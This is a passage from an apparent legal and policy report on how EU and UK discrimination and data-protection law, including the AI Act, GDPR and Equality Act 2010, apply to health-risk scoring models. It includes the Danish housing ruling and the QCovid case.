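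The comparison is weaker in three respects. First, CHEZ's rule depended entirely on the district, but a crime rate may barely change a score that also uses a patient's diagnoses, and a claimant would have to show that the crime rate affected what happened to people. Second, a developer may have good evidence that the crime rate predicts the outcome, whereas CHEZ never offered such evidence for its claims. Third, a letter offering preventive medicine does not harm the people who receive it. People outside high-crime areas might complain about not getting one, but if the illness is rarer among them, as in world one, the programme could point to their lower risk.

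### Danish housing and the make-up of an area

A later judgment on Danish public housing law helps to distinguish a crime rate from a direct measure of who lives in an area. Eurojus' *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* explains that the law classifies a public housing area as "vulnerable" if it meets two of four criteria concerning employment, criminal records, education and income. If most residents are also "non-Western" immigrants or their descendants, the area moves into a harsher category. After five years in that category, the municipality and housing association must plan to reduce public family housing to 40% of homes, which can mean evicting tenants.

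In its press release on the ruling, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union leaves the Danish judges to decide whether this is direct discrimination. They must compare the affected areas with others that have similar social problems but fewer immigrants, where tenants face a lower risk of losing their homes. It does not matter that the category "non-Western" includes many ethnic groups. According to Eurojus, the judgment points strongly towards direct discrimination.

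The crime and income criteria alone did not put anyone's tenancy at risk, so the judgment does not make them unlawful. It does suggest that a developer takes a much greater legal risk by using an area's share of minority residents than by using its crime rate. A vendor might use an area's ethnic make-up to estimate its crime, so an EU buyer of modelled crime figures should ask for a written list of the inputs.

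### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists laws on product safety, including the law on medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These dates are now in force:

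| Health use | Route into the high-risk class | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for health care services | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients and ranking of emergency calls | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need approval from an outside body | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

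The original dates were August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for medical devices. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private insurer could therefore buy a pricing model in 2027 and use it for years outside these rules, as long as its design didn't change significantly.

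Many health-risk classifiers will come under the AI Act as medical devices, because EU device law covers software meant to predict disease in individual patients. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that a device is high-risk only if it must be assessed by a third party. Simple devices that manufacturers self-certify are not high-risk, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for these products, which would leave only light duties under the AI Act.

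A fixed age-and-sex rule would probably not count as AI under the Act, which excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, but discrimination law still applies to it. The Act is narrower here than the US regulation on decision support tools, which covers even a printed flowchart.

Article 10 sets the duties on data, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act. Providers, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop a system or have it developed, must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also

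- state their assumptions about what the data measure
- examine the data for biases that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination
- take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data and decide how to deal with them
- take account of the place and setting where people will use the system.

The duty to state assumptions is useful here because a provider that trained a model on medical costs would have to explain why cost is a good measure of need. A provider that used police records would have to state whether the records are meant to measure danger, poverty or something else. The Act sets no limit on acceptable differences between groups, so a provider could meet these duties and still lose a discrimination case.

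### Sensitive data and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnic origin, health, genetic data and sexual orientation, according to *Article 4a*, a web page with the EU AI Act's text and definitions. Organisations may process such data only under a specific exception, such as explicit consent or the provision of medical care. A health-risk score is health data. Age, sex and an area's crime rate are not special categories, so an audit by age and sex is legally simpler than one by ethnicity.

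The 2026 amendment made audits by ethnicity easier. The AI Act had previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data in order to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a, already in force, extends this to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. A hospital can now rely on it to audit a model that it bought. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

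1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit any reuse of the data and keep them secure, for instance by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
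6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The fourth condition makes it hard for a hospital to send patients' ethnicity to a vendor or outside auditor under this article. The hospital may have to run the tests itself and share only the results. The fifth condition is compatible with averaging out a group, since the developer could delete the data after training, but recalibrating by group would need a different legal basis. The article does not oblige anyone outside the high-risk class to look for bias.

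Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Automatically refusing someone treatment would plainly be significant, but inviting them to a check-up probably would not be. An organisation can make such a decision only if a law authorises it, the person explicitly consents or a contract makes it necessary. A contract is not enough if the decision uses health data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if another company relies heavily on the score. A vendor could therefore come under Article 22 even if a hospital employee formally approves each outcome.

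The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### The Equality Act 2010

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the main constraint is the Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland. It protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, and applies to services and public functions as well as work. Its definition of indirect discrimination is close to the EU's. An organisation can defend a neutral rule by showing that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Since January 2024, section 19A of the Equality Act has also preserved the principle that protected Nikolova, so a person outside the disadvantaged group can claim if the same rule harms them in the same way.

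Unusually, the Act allows an organisation to justify direct discrimination when it is based on age. Insurers have a specific exception for using age if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. Health services have no such exception and must justify each age limit. For example, the National Health Service (NHS) uses both age and sex to decide whom to invite for routine breast screening, inviting women from the age of 50 until they turn 71. It could defend the age limits with evidence on how the benefits and harms of screening change with age. The Act's ban on age discrimination in services does not protect anyone under 18.

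The Equality Act 2010 provides no general justification defence for direct sex discrimination, but it permits separate or single-sex services in certain circumstances. Britain has kept the ban on sex-based insurance pricing that followed Test-Achats. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Act means biological sex, so a data column recording legal sex may not match the Act's definition.

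Using a crime rate would again raise the question of indirect discrimination by race. Poverty is not a protected characteristic, so a patient could not bring a discrimination claim merely because a model penalised poor areas.

The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies to have due regard, when they make decisions, to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in *Bridges* (2020), a case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer's refusal to disclose its training data did not excuse them. An NHS body that bought a health-risk classifier without checking its performance by group would be open to the same criticism, even if nobody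 could prove that the model discriminated.

### QCovid

QCovid, an official British model from a team led by the University of Oxford, combines personal characteristics with area deprivation. England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned the work, and the Office for National Statistics validated the model, according to the Usher Institute's *QCovid algorithm to help identify those at high risk from COVID-19*. In February 2021, NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's data systems, used QCovid to search patient records for people at high risk from COVID-19.

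The inputs included age, sex registered at birth, ethnicity, deprivation, body mass index (BMI) and various illnesses. According to the official record by the Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital, the underlying research used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the rate of an event such as death. The research measured deprivation with the Townsend score, which does not include recorded crime.

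Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported at the launch that 1.7 million people would join England's list of patients advised to shield (stay at home and avoid contact with others). Doctors were to prioritise 820,000 of them for vaccination. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre put the number of people identified at up to 1.5 million, about 700,000 of whom would already have had a vaccine because they were over 70.

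The same flag brought a benefit, an earlier vaccine, and a burden, advice to shield. According to the NHS Data Dictionary's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*, NHS Digital chose to overestimate risk where it was uncertain, so that fewer people would miss out on help. Pulse reported that more than 400,000 patients might have had inflated scores because the system filled in default values for missing information, including BMI and ethnicity. Overestimating risk is a reasonable way to ration vaccines cautiously, but it may also have led some people to isolate needlessly.

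Ethnicity was the hardest input to defend legally. It could put one person ahead of another with an otherwise identical record, and British law provides no general justification for direct race discrimination. The government could have argued that the two were not in comparable circumstances because their risks differed. But the EU's judges rejected that reasoning about women and men in a Belgian case on insurance premiums. The government could more safely have relied on the Equality Act's provision for positive action, which allows proportionate steps to meet a group's different needs or reduce its disadvantage.

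The equality duty required the public bodies involved to consider these effects, but not to publish a formal assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Why the COVID-19 shielded patient list might both compound and address inequalities* (2021) argued that using ethnicity and deprivation could reduce unequal harm from the virus but also risked discriminatory effects. A useful equality analysis would have compared missed cases and needless shielding across ethnic groups, with a separate count for patients whose ethnicity the NHS had never recorded.
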